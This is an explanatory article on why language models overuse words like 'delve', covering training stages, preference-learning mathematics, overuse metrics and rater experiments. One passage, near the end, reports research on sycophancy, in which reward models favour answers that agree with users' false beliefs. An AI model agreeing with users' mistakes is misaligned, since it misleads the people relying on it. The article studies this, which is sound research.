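# Why language models overuse certain words, and when that counts as misalignment

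## How a language model comes to favour certain words

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one word or word fragment at a time, and they use some words much more often than people do. The best-known case is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical abstracts, and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. With abstracts averaging a little under 200 words, that is a rise from roughly one abstract in 24,000 to one in 360. Over the same years, "underscores" rose tenfold and "intricate" sevenfold. No new development in biomedicine explains these increases. The most likely explanation is that researchers had begun to draft with ChatGPT, which used these words more than human authors did. In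 a Florida State University news item about the study, *Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?* (2025), Juzek, a computational linguist, said that it is normal for the use of a word or two to shift over the years but odd for dozens to shift at once.

The habit persists in models newer than that version of ChatGPT, and it appears in languages other than English. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity", though it ranks only 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words the models gave. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, complete half-finished news sentences. In 24 of the 34 languages, verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the 200 words the model overused most.

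A lexical preference is a tendency to choose one word more readily than its alternatives. It becomes overuse when the word appears more often than in a stated baseline, such as human abstracts from 2020. We have to ask where the preference comes from before asking whether it is only a matter of style or a case of misalignment, meaning a gap between what a model does and what people want from it. A developer who wants to remove a word needs to know which part of the training to change, and the source may also affect how seriously anyone should take the overuse.

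### Probabilities for the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each pick affects the ones after it, so "into" is nearly certain after "delves".

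A text that begins "This paper" could go on with "explores", "examines" or "delves into", with almost no difference in meaning. Juzek and Ward's materials for an experiment include a pair of abstracts on spinal cord injury, one of which opens with "This study delves into the impacts of" and the other with "This study explores the impact of". No fact about spinal injuries determines which verb to use, so a model's choice depends on the probability it gives each one.

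Suppose, hypothetically, that a model choosing the verb for the opening of an abstract gives "explores" a probability of 40%, "examines" 35% and "delves" 1%. A preference for "delves" means that its probability is higher than it would otherwise be, in this opening and in many like it. The model calculates these probabilities from its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and has no list of favourite words that an engineer could edit. The shift can be small. If "delves" goes from 1% to 5%, most abstracts still open with another verb and the reader of any one of them notices nothing, but the word appears five times as often across the whole database.

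### One verb, from pretraining to output

Training starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows a little more probable next time. Over many repetitions, the model's probabilities approach the proportions in the text. If "explores" appears forty times for every "delves" in abstracts, then before any later training the model will lean towards that ratio in abstracts and towards a different one in travel writing.

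The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar.

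Post-training, which covers all training after that point, turns the base model into an instruct model that answers requests. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, again token by token. The model learns the wording of the examples as well as their format, so if the sample abstracts often use "delves into", the model becomes more likely to use it. The wording it learns depends heavily on who wrote the examples. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential 2022 model, used around 10,000 examples, mainly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's preference for a word, even if no person ever preferred it.

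In the next stage, preference learning, raters paid by the developer or a contractor compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then have the language model write many answers and adjust it to favour those that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rated pairs.

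Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular text, whereas preference learning, as Lambert points out, works on the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid. Raters don't mark individual words, but if abstracts with "delves into" win somewhat more than half of their comparisons, training will make the phrase more probable, whatever the reason for the wins. The raters may like the phrase, or they may have no opinion on it and like other things that tend to appear with it, such as a confident opening sentence. Lambert describes preference learning as largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, which makes it an obvious possible cause of the overuse.

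RLHF rewards answers that the model itself has written, so it has little opportunity to reinforce a verb that the model almost never produces. Developers also commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with.

A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The wording of a response doesn't affect the check, but training can still raise the probability of words that happened to accompany correct answers.

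After training, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words is called decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and setting a parameter called temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be drawn. Decoding can therefore make the leading verb more dominant and a less likely one rarer or absent. With the invented figures above, greedy decoding would never open this abstract with "delves". Changing the temperature cannot move "delves" ahead of "explores" in the model's ranking.

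Real training recipes are messier than this sequence. DeepSeek trained R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with a large round of reinforcement learning, filtered the resulting model's outputs into a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on that set and then returned to reinforcement learning. Other laboratories train several specialist models and use them as teachers for a final one; Lambert says Kimi K3 had nine. Because one stage's output becomes another stage's training text, a word that became more common through a reward can later appear in the examples a model learns to imitate. Someone who has only the finished model cannot tell from its wording which stage was responsible.

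Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a base and an instruct version of Llama. They considered preference learning the most plausible reason for the difference in vocabulary, because supervised fine-tuning was not known to cause overuse. Parikh studied open models whose developers had released versions from between the stages, and found that supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single shift towards the answers that most models share, while later stages changed little. Both findings could be right for the text they examined, since Parikh studied one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a tree" and Juzek and Ward studied scientific abstracts.

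### What "unintended" means

A lexical preference is unintended when no one who built the model aimed at it. Juzek and Ward call overuse an "accidental byproduct" of the effort to bring models into line with human expectations. Some preferences are intended, such as a chatbot's use of "ahoy" when a developer has instructed it to talk like a pirate. But it is hard to find anybody who wanted models to overuse "delves". A rater who prefers one abstract to another is comparing two texts, and has no view on how often a model should use a certain verb across millions of them.

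Developers can train a model to use a style they want and unintentionally teach it to favour certain words as well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a training reward that was meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" manner but also favoured metaphors about goblins.

Users may like a word preference that nobody intended, as some liked the goblins. The company may also know about it, as OpenAI did when it publicly acknowledged ChatGPT's overuse of certain words in April 2024. If a company notices such a preference and leaves it alone, the preference is still unintended, but the company bears more responsibility for it. For most commercial models, outsiders have to infer that a preference was unintended, because companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data or say who their raters are. A hidden instruction to reward scholarly-sounding vocabulary would look much the same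 from outside as an accident.

### The candidate causes

In 2024 Juzek and Ward gave the problem a name, "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation", and set out the possible explanations:

- The pretraining data may contain the words as often as the model uses them. They would then be overused against PubMed, but not against the text that the model was built from.
- The fine-tuning data may favour them, for instance through the sample dialogues that teach a chatbot how a conversation goes.
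- The architecture may privilege some words in a way that nobody has yet recognised. For nearly all current models this means the transformer, a particular design of neural network.
- The choice of algorithms may play a part, such as the one that cuts text into tokens.
- Context priming may be at work: a request for scientific prose may bring up words that the model associates with science.
- Human feedback may carry a preference for the words, if raters gave higher marks to answers that contained them.
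- Other choices may contribute, among them temperature and similar settings.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and the two researchers thought this was probable. For example, pretraining can make "delves" an acceptable but uncommon way to open an abstract, fine-tuning examples can make it more common, and raters' preferences can then make it more common still. The goblin references in OpenAI's models had at least two causes, a reward and the later reuse of outputs that the reward had shaped.

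Causes can also depend on each other. Raters can't reward a word they like if the model never writes it, and if the model sometimes writes a word but raters are indifferent to it, its share stays roughly the same. When overuse needs both conditions, there is no good way to say what percentage each contributed. The combination of causes may also differ from word to word.

Several explanations on the list, such as context priming, would be incomplete even if they were true. If a request for scientific prose leads a model to write "delves", context priming doesn't explain why the model associates that word with science more strongly than scientists did before 2023. Scientific context also can't be the only trigger, because Juzek found the "emphasise" verbs in continuations of news.

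The architectural explanation has the most serious gap, because architecture cannot explain by itself why models favour these particular words. Before training, nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes "delves" from "explores"; both are vocabulary entries with arbitrary numbers attached. If someone swapped the two words throughout the training data, the trained model should favour the other one, provided that the software splits both into tokens in the same way. Architecture might explain why models have favourites at all, or why they exaggerate small differences in their data. Juzek and Ward note that even if the architectural explanation proved correct, it would still be unclear why models favour these words.

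The researchers also found some evidence by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the base model and the chat version, which has been through fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both versions 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them, then used each model's own probabilities to measure how predictable the text was, with lower scores meaning more predictable. With the base model, the two sets scored almost the same, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for ChatGPT's. With the chat version, they scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's prose was clearly more predictable. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference points to post-training. However, the test scores whole abstracts, and something other than the favoured words, such as sentence structure, may account for part of the gap.

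The list, which mentions human feedback and describes fine-tuning data as sample dialogues, is partly out of date. Models now write most of the fine-tuning examples in recipes such as Tülu 3's, and automatic rewards have replaced some human ratings. Training can therefore make a word more common even when no person has compared two answers.

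## Measuring overuse and choosing what to compare it with

Whether Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, overuses the phrase "rather than" depends on which year's papers it is compared with. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model wrote full papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers on natural language processing. For papers from 2019, the model used the phrase 0.75 times per thousand words, about ten times the original papers' rate of 0.07. For papers from 2026, the model's rate was 1.03, slightly below the original papers' 1.11. The phrase had become about seven times as common in the field between those years, probably because many authors had begun to write with the help of such models.

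Researchers have compared models' output with four kinds of baseline: text that people wrote from the same starting point, the base model's output, the text the model learned from, and readers' expectations.

### Twenty-one words from 26.7 million abstracts

The PubMed figures for "delves" come from a three-step search that Juzek and Ward carried out in 2024. They began with 26.7 million abstracts, about 5.2 billion words, and compared each word's frequency in 2020 with its frequency in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had risen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the rises had an obvious cause, such as the coronavirus variant that made "omicron" a common word. The two researchers therefore worked separately down the list from the largest percentage rise, removing year numbers and any word whose rise they could attribute to scientific advances or world events. They kept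 any word they disagreed about, and stopped when they had 50 words.

An unexplained rise in a word's use can still have causes other than chatbots. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, but nobody had noticed ChatGPT overusing it. So the second step was to find out which words the model overuses. Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences each, and then write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary, much as a researcher at the time might have given it notes. The model refused a few, which left 9,953. Each new abstract could be compared with the human one for the same paper, so differences in subject matter could not explain much of the difference in vocabulary.

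In the third step they kept only the words that ChatGPT also used significantly more than the human authors did, which left 21 of the 50. Four of these are "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving", because the method counts each inflected form separately. The others include "showcasing", "boasts", "garnered", "surpassing" and "comprehending".

The weak point is the filtering by hand. Two other people might have found explanations for different words, and nobody can apply the method to a language they don't read well. The stopping rule also affects the result. Juzek and Ward took 50 words from near the top of a list of thousands, ordered by percentage increase, which favoured words that were rare in 2020. A common word whose use rose by half would have been far down the list. The historical step would also miss a word that ChatGPT overuses but authors routinely delete from their abstracts.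 Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release, so some of the rise might have happened without it.

### The Lexical Alignment Score

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) dropped both the hand filtering and the historical comparison. They took 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and split each one at the sentence boundary nearest its middle. Models continued the first half, and the original second half served as the human baseline. The researchers tested the base and instruct versions of six model families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi), all with greedy decoding.

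Counting every occurrence of a word in the continuations would give unusual documents too much weight. If a model wrote "EuroQol", the name of a health questionnaire, many times in two continuations, the word would look overused. Counting the documents that contain a word solves this, but longer documents are more likely to contain it. Juzek and colleagues therefore took a 50-token window from each text, at the same relative position in the human and model versions, and recorded only whether the word was in it. They grouped inflected forms, so "delves" and "delved" count as one word.

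If *c* out of *R* windows contain a word, they estimate its prevalence as

(*c* + ½) / (*R* + 1).

The added half (Jeffreys smoothing) gives a word that never appears a prevalence slightly above zero. With tens of thousands of windows, it changes little else.

A word's Lexical Alignment Score is the share of the model's windows that contain it minus the share of human windows that do. A word that appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human windows scores 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. A word that appears in 7% of the model's windows and 10% of the human windows scores −0.03, which means the model underuses it.

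The researchers score a whole text by squaring the scores of its words, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so that overuse and underuse don't cancel out. In their example, "Our work shows how" scores about 0.014. Replacing "shows" with "highlights", a word that models overuse, raises the score to 0.019.

In five of the six families, the instruct model was modestly closer to human usage than its base model. On another 8,400 abstracts, OLMo's score fell from 0.0345 for the base model to 0.0317 for the instruct model, while the score for Llama, the exception, rose from 0.0331 to 0.0338. Even the human text scored 0.0304, since people also use the words on which models diverge from them.

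But when the researchers counted only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the instruct model was further from human usage than the base model in four families, and its advantage shrank in the other two. The overall improvement must therefore come largely from grammatical words. For example, base models used "that" in about 13 more windows per hundred than people did, and instruct models in only six or seven more. Post-training seems to have brought the models' use of grammatical words closer to people's, but moved their choice of content words, which people had complained about, further away.

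The results held up with other random window positions, and the method recovered 240 of the 291 AI-associated words on an earlier list by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues. But the method has been tried only on the second halves of scientific abstracts, where a word like "firstly" has less reason to appear. The models were mid-sized and open. The researchers left out ChatGPT because OpenAI has released no base version since GPT-4 and no longer lets users set the temperature to 0.

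### Common words and rare ones

"These" has the highest score in this ranking, 0.162, followed by the "to" of infinitives, and "delve" is far below them. The highest-scoring content words are "suggest", "finding" and "furthermore", and "highlight" is twentieth, with 0.059.

"Delve" is missing because it is rare even when overused. Suppose a model wrote "delves" at the rate PubMed abstracts reached in 2024, 14.38 times per million words. The word would then appear in about seven of every 10,000 fifty-word windows, compared with about one in 100,000 at the 2020 rate. That is a difference of only 0.0007, even though the word is almost seventy times as common. Ratios instead favor rare words. A word that people already use in 10% of windows can't become more than ten times as prevalent, so it can't score as high as "delves" on a ratio.

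In his study of 34 languages, Juzek ranked words by the logarithm of the ratio of model to human prevalence. The table shows four English words from about 100,000 news sentences that GPT-4.1-mini completed, with windows of 12 tokens. The last two columns are calculated from his counts.

| Word | Human windows | Model windows | Difference in prevalence | Ratio, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
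| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 0.0516 | 314 |
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 0.0042 | 843 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 0.0006 | 119 |
| introspective | 0 | 24 | 0.0002 | 49 |

"Additionally" ranks first by ratio, and "emphasize" ranks first by difference, by a wide margin. The ratios for the rarest words are also unstable. If a single human sentence had contained "additionally", its ratio would have dropped from 843 to 281. To limit this problem, Juzek scored only words that appeared in at least 20 of the model's windows.

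Which measure is better depends on the question. A difference score measures how much of a text the model's preferences have changed, while a ratio identifies the words that most suggest a model wrote it. The ratio is also closer to what readers notice.

### Which human text?

Juzek and colleagues compared each model-written ending with a human one. Most comparisons are looser, which can make a word look overused when it isn't, or hide real overuse. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared emails, essays, workplace messages and social media posts by 18 recent models with human writing from before ChatGPT: emails from the energy company Enron, blog posts, tweets and messages from the chat service Discord. The lowest rate of em dashes for any model in any of the four kinds of writing was twelve times the highest human rate.

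One of those models was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared the same model with 10,000 human web articles on matching topics and found that the model used em dashes much less often than the human writers did. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing firm, and researchers still need to check its counts. The writing tasks also differed, but an obvious reason for the disagreement is that Enron's employees and early Twitter users hardly ever typed an em dash, whereas people who write web articles often do. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they measured may reflect typography and the age of the texts as much as style.

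*SlopBench* also found that all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in all four kinds of writing, which contradicts the common complaint that AI prose has a limited vocabulary. Earlier research had found that instruct models were less varied than an older generation of models, but it didn't compare them with people. Part of the gap in *SlopBench* may exist because the human messages were short, although the models' vocabulary was also more varied in email, where the lengths were similar.

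*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on models' frequent use of self-correcting phrases like "not this but that", recommends a separate human baseline for each genre, taken where possible from text that predates generative models. The case of "rather than" shows why the date matters. But human usage also changes for reasons unrelated to models, so a model that had kept up with those changes would seem to overuse newer words when compared with older text.

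### The base model and the training data

Comparing an instruct model with its own base version doesn't require a human baseline. In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had both versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-abstracts. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model's output to 51.4 in the instruct model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact percentage increase for "nuanced" (over 8,000%) means little, because 0.6 per million in a text of that size is about one occurrence. The twenty largest increases also include "radar" and "theanine", an amino acid found in tea, which are more likely to reflect the subjects of a few abstracts than a general tendency to overuse the words.

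The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors too. But a word that an instruct model overuses against human text may not stand out against the base model, because the base model can overuse it as well. In the six families that Juzek and colleagues tested, "suggest" scored 0.096 for base models and 0.093 for instruct models, so instruct models overuse it against human text but not against their own base versions. "Highlight" scored 0.059 for instruct models and did not reach the base models' top twenty, where the lowest score was 0.021. The same researchers built a second measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, to separate cases like these.

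Testing whether a model simply repeats its training data requires that data as a baseline, and outsiders don't have it for commercial models. In 2024, Juzek and Ward used stand-ins, which were abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, a large collection consisting mostly of news, and Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages. ChatGPT's abstracts contained the 21 words far more often than any of these. This makes straightforward copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the real training data included much more of the web, and an average over a whole collection can hide a part of it where words like "delve" are very common.

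### What readers expect

Readers don't have word counts, so they judge overuse by their sense of what is normal. To measure that sense, two of the researchers in the "rather than" study read 1,000 passages containing the phrase, without knowing where each came from, and marked the uses that annoyed them. The first reader objected to 1.6% of the uses from 2019 and 11.5% of those from a sample of 2026 papers. The second objected to none from 2019 and 8.3% from the 2026 sample. Of the 116 uses in the 2026 sample that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

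About nine in ten uses in 2026 therefore did not bother a given reader, although the phrase had become seven times as common. But the chance of annoying a reader rises with the number of uses in a paper. If each use has a probability *p* of annoying someone, a paper with *k* uses has a probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> of containing at least one that does. The median 2026 paper had six uses, so its probability of annoying the first reader was 1 − 0.885<sup>6</sup>, or about 52%. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimated that 51% of the 2026 papers contained a use that would annoy the first reader and 42% contained one that would annoy the second. The first reader's figure for 2019 papers was about 1%.

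There were only two readers, and both expected the newer papers to annoy them more. Hiding the source of each passage kept that expectation from affecting particular judgements, but the expectation may still have made them more alert to the phrase. Their reactions also depended on how the phrase was used, not only on how often it appeared. The uses that annoyed them tended to disparage the rejected alternative, which was sometimes an option that no competent researcher would defend. A count of "rather than" doesn't distinguish those uses from a useful contrast between two methods.

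### Other languages and newer models

The 34-language study extends the comparison with human text beyond scientific English. Besides the verbs for "emphasise", nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were among the 200 most overused content words in 20 of the languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. Juzek also found that in 26 languages, the top 20 words became more common in published news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Across all 34 languages, use of these words rose by an average of 15.1%, while a control group of words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5%. Use of the top words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian. The figures for single languages are less reliable than the overall pattern because the mix of news sites in the data changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct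 for that.

These lists describe OpenAI's models better than other companies' models. Juzek compared the English ranking from GPT-4.1-mini with rankings from other models. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.92 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.85 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 for Google's Gemini.

The words that models overuse also change over time. In *SlopBench*, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. The tasks were everyday ones and included no scientific abstracts, where "delve" first attracted attention, so models may still overuse it there, but it is no longer a good general test. "Rather than" has become more common. When writing papers from the 2019 titles and abstracts, GPT-4o (2024) used it 0.08 times per thousand words, no more than the original authors did. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times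 and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's favour "via" and "beyond" in the titles of papers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed technical English of Claude Code and other coding agents, which includes expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on".

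Graphite's counts support this. Druck found that 65% of the distinctive words and phrases belonged to only one model family, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra shared just 45% of theirs. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. If academic researchers confirm this, any fixed list of AI words, including the 21 from 2024, will go out of date within a model generation or two. Researchers can rerun a procedure such as the Lexical Alignment Score on each new model.

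Some newer habits are hard to capture in a list of single words. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied nine current or near-current models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai in casual chat, coding sessions and student-style essays. They looked for features that psycholinguists associate with slower reading, including nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("where this asymmetry bites"), and pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a large reference collection.

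They used two baselines. One was human writing of roughly the same kind: film subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange questions and answers for coding, and highly rated school essays. The other was the model's own text, with each sentence machine-translated into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but changes much of the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing without it. Translation makes the phrasing of almost any text more common, which would exaggerate the measured overuse. But the word-pair measure hardly changed for the older Llama models, so translation alone can't explain the large changes in the newer ones.

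All nine models used more unusual word pairs and more inanimate subjects of this kind than the human writers. Most also put more nouns in a row. The study covered only ten chat topics, five programming projects and seven essay questions, and film dialogue differs from a conversation with a chatbot. The comparison between two of Anthropic's models doesn't depend on that match, because both did the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 measurements, and on eight of them the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

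## How raters' preferences become overused words

In 2025, Juzek and Ward asked 400 people to choose between abstracts with many of the words that a model overuses and abstracts with few. The participants chose the abstracts with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This slight preference might explain a much larger change in vocabulary. In the same study, Llama's instruct version used "secondly" seventeen times as often as its base version. If raters' preferences caused the change, training must have greatly amplified them. The mathematics of preference learning shows how this can happen, but only under assumptions that real training partly violates.

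### From choices to probabilities

Developers usually convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things that people compare in pairs. It gives every answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often one answer beats the other:

odds that raters choose A over B = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

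Here exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal rewards have odds of 1, an even split. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% has odds of 0.524/0.476, or about 1.10. The natural logarithm of those odds is the reward gap, about 0.096.

Once a reward model can estimate these rewards, developers train the language model to earn high ones. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because without it the model would end up giving the same top-scoring answer every time. If an answer has probability *p*<sub>0</sub> before this training and *p* afterwards, the drift is the average of ln(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) over the model's answers. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

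At the best balance between reward and penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That is true only if *r* − β ln(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) has the same value for every answer to the request, and rearranging this condition gives

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> × exp(*r*/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), apart from that constant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same formula, although their β is the inverse of this one.

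When we compare two answers, *Z* cancels out. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β), which is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If the raters' odds are 1.10, this factor is 1.10<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, when β is 0.1, and 1.10<sup>50</sup>, or about 120, when β is 0.02.

Suppose that before preference learning, 1% of a model's abstracts on some topic contain the favoured wording, and that these abstracts otherwise get the same reward as the rest. With β at 0.1, their share rises to about 2.6%. With β at 0.02, it rises to about 55%, even though raters prefer the wording only 52.4% of the time.

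DPO aims at the same optimum without using a reward model. *SP^2DPO* (2026) derives the method by substituting the optimum above into the Bradley-Terry formula. Rearranging the optimum shows that an answer's reward equals β ln(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) plus a constant, so the change in the language model's probabilities can stand in for the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry, as Lambert shows. If raters choose A over B with odds of 1.10, the best fit again multiplies the model's odds by 2.6 when β is 0.1.

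The formula is the same wherever the reward comes from. A reward that developers design themselves, like the one behind OpenAI's goblins, can multiply a word's frequency in the same way, even if no rater liked the word.

### What the calculation assumes

The reward gap of 0.096 is the combined effect of several words, because the abstracts in each pair differed in several places. If ten words each contributed a tenth of the gap, training would multiply the odds of any one of them by only 1.1 with β at 0.1, and by 1.6 with β at 0.02. But one word may account for most of the gap.

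The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles both β and every reward, the optimum stays the same. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the scale in principle, but developers can rescale a reward model's scores before using them, so β = 0.1 in one recipe may be a much stronger penalty than β = 0.1 in another.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.1 for DPO and a starting β of 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With β at 0.01, the formula would turn a 52.4% preference into a factor of almost 15,000, which is too large to expect from an actual training run. The calculation shows that even a tiny preference can matter, but it can't predict how common a word will become.

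Training can make a word rarer even if raters choose answers containing it more than half the time. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when training pressure is weak, a habit becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. The difference in average reward depends on the average logarithm of the odds that raters choose an answer with the habit over one without it, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that answers containing "intricate" win 56% of the time against nine in ten of the alternatives, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, an outstanding answer that happens not to contain the word. Raters would choose "intricate" in 50.9% of all comparisons, but weak training pressure would still make it rarer. Under stronger pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether the habit becomes more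 common.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others. The difference in average score thus predicted whether agreement became more or less common, and the same mathematics applies to habits of wording.

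### The first rating experiment

To find out whether raters favour these words, Juzek and Ward ran an exploratory study in 2024 with 201 participants in India. They had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite short PubMed abstracts from 2020 in two ways. For one version, they asked it to use four words drawn at random from their list of 21, such as "surpasses" and "emphasizing", and had it revise the text until at least three words from the list appeared. For the other, they banned all 21 words and another 21 like them.

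More than half of the abstracts containing the overused words had "delve" in their first sentence. Juzek and Ward limited abstracts that opened this way to 15 of the 30 test pairs to keep participants from guessing the purpose of the study. Each participant saw five test pairs mixed with ten distractor pairs, in which neither abstract contained the overused words, along with checks on attention and language ability.

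After exclusions, 607 of a possible 1,005 ratings of the test pairs remained. Participants chose the version without the favoured words slightly more often, but the difference from the distractor pairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). In the pairs where one version opened with "delve", participants chose the other version about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they slightly preferred the version with the favoured words, by about 52% to 48%, which could also easily be due to chance.

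The study was too small to reliably detect the 52.4% preference found a year later. With 607 ratings, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a true preference of that size would often look like no preference. The materials also worked against the hypothesis. Juzek and Ward point out that forcing "surpasses" into an abstract that doesn't describe one thing outperforming another makes the abstract worse. Participants may therefore have been penalising clumsy writing rather than the word itself.

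The date of the study may explain why participants disliked "delve". The word was notorious by 2024, and the researchers suspect that their participants, who were probably young and interested in technology, had heard about its reputation. The raters whose choices shaped ChatGPT-3.5 made those choices before the word had that reputation, so the experiment can't show whether they liked it. The researchers also separated the two kinds of pair only after noticing how many abstracts opened with "delve".

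### The second rating experiment

In the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward generated the abstracts differently. They reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords and had Llama 3.2's instruct version write 500 abstracts from each set, using prompts that didn't mention any favoured words. They then scored each abstract by adding up points for its words, based on how much more often the instruct model used each word than the base model did. A word whose frequency had risen by 100% added 0.1 points, and "nuanced", which had risen by more than 8,000%, added over 8.

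For each set of keywords, the researchers paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 length-matched pairs with the largest score differences. The versions heavy in overused words averaged 7.2, and the others averaged 1.7. A few conspicuous words can produce a difference that large, since "reliance" and "generalizability" each add more than 3 points.

The researchers recruited their 400 participants in Global South countries where English is official or widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each participant judged 20 test pairs, arranged left and right at random. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of the 4,039 usable ratings. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test.

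The result is less secure than that probability makes it look. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%: 158 failed attention checks, 18 answered too fast and 11 completed too few items. They cite earlier online studies with similar rates, and removing people who click without reading is sensible. But paid raters under time pressure may read as hastily as some of the excluded participants did. If hasty readers rely more on impressive words, the preference in real rating data would be stronger than the measured 52.4%, and if they choose at random, it would be weaker.

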